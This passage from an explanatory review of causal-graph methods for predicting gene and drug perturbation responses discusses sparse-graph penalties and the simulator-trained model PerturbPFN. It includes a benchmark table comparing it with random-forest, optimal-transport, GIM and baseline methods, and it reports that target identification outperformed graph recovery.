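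A sparse graph therefore seems to help this model, but the test doesn't show that the arrows have to be correct. Penalizing arrows also makes a model simpler, which can improve predictions from limited data even if the remaining arrows are wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare predictions made with the learned graph and with a random graph with the same number of arrows. They could also remove the arrows, as Zhang and colleagues did.

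### Learning from simulated cells

*PerturbPFN* (Gao, Hernández-Lobato and Guo, 2026) avoids the shortage of known answers by training only on simulated data. Its simulator generates networks of 40 to 60 genes, drugs that act on a few of those genes, and noisy readings of the results, so the correct graph, targets and strengths are known during training. Given a new dataset, the trained model estimates all three without further training and uses them in an SCM to predict the response.

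The model was tested on real cells treated with drugs, so the results are only indirect evidence about gene perturbations. The 12 tests covered four drugs in three types of cell. In each test, the model was given data on the lower doses of one drug and all doses of the other three, and had to predict the effect of the first drug's highest dose, which was not in its data.

The overall score in the table combines errors in the average response, the correlation across genes and the match between whole populations of cells. A method would score 1 if it had the best result on every measure in every test.

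| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Random-forest learner | 0.887 |
| PerturbPFN | 0.839 |
| Conditional optimal transport | 0.825 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.821 |
| GIM | 0.615 |
| Copying the nearest lower dose | 0.601 |
| Assuming the drug has no effect | 0.023 |

PerturbPFN was best at matching whole populations but came second overall to a method that doesn't estimate a causal graph. GIM, the only other method that estimates a graph, targets and strengths, did barely better than copying the nearest lower dose. Because these comparisons are between complete models, they don't separate the contribution of PerturbPFN's graph from that of its estimated targets or its simulated training data.

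In simulated data, the targets may matter more for prediction than the graph. On new data from the same simulator, PerturbPFN identified the targets well, with an F1 score of 0.765, where 1 is perfect. Its graph scored only 0.326, meaning about a third of the arrows were right, even when Gao and colleagues gave the method the correct number of arrows. The predicted changes were still broadly in the right direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.744 to the true changes. It may therefore be possible to predict much of the response to a drug from the genes it acts on, without knowing exactly how the effects spread.

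Gao and colleagues also evaluated the graph separately, using gene readings from 38 people. PerturbPFN's graph matched known biological pathways best of the six tested. Another test measured how well each graph helped a simple model predict readings from perturbed cells. PerturbPFN's graph scored 0.073, while a graph built from ordinary correlations between genes scored 0.188.
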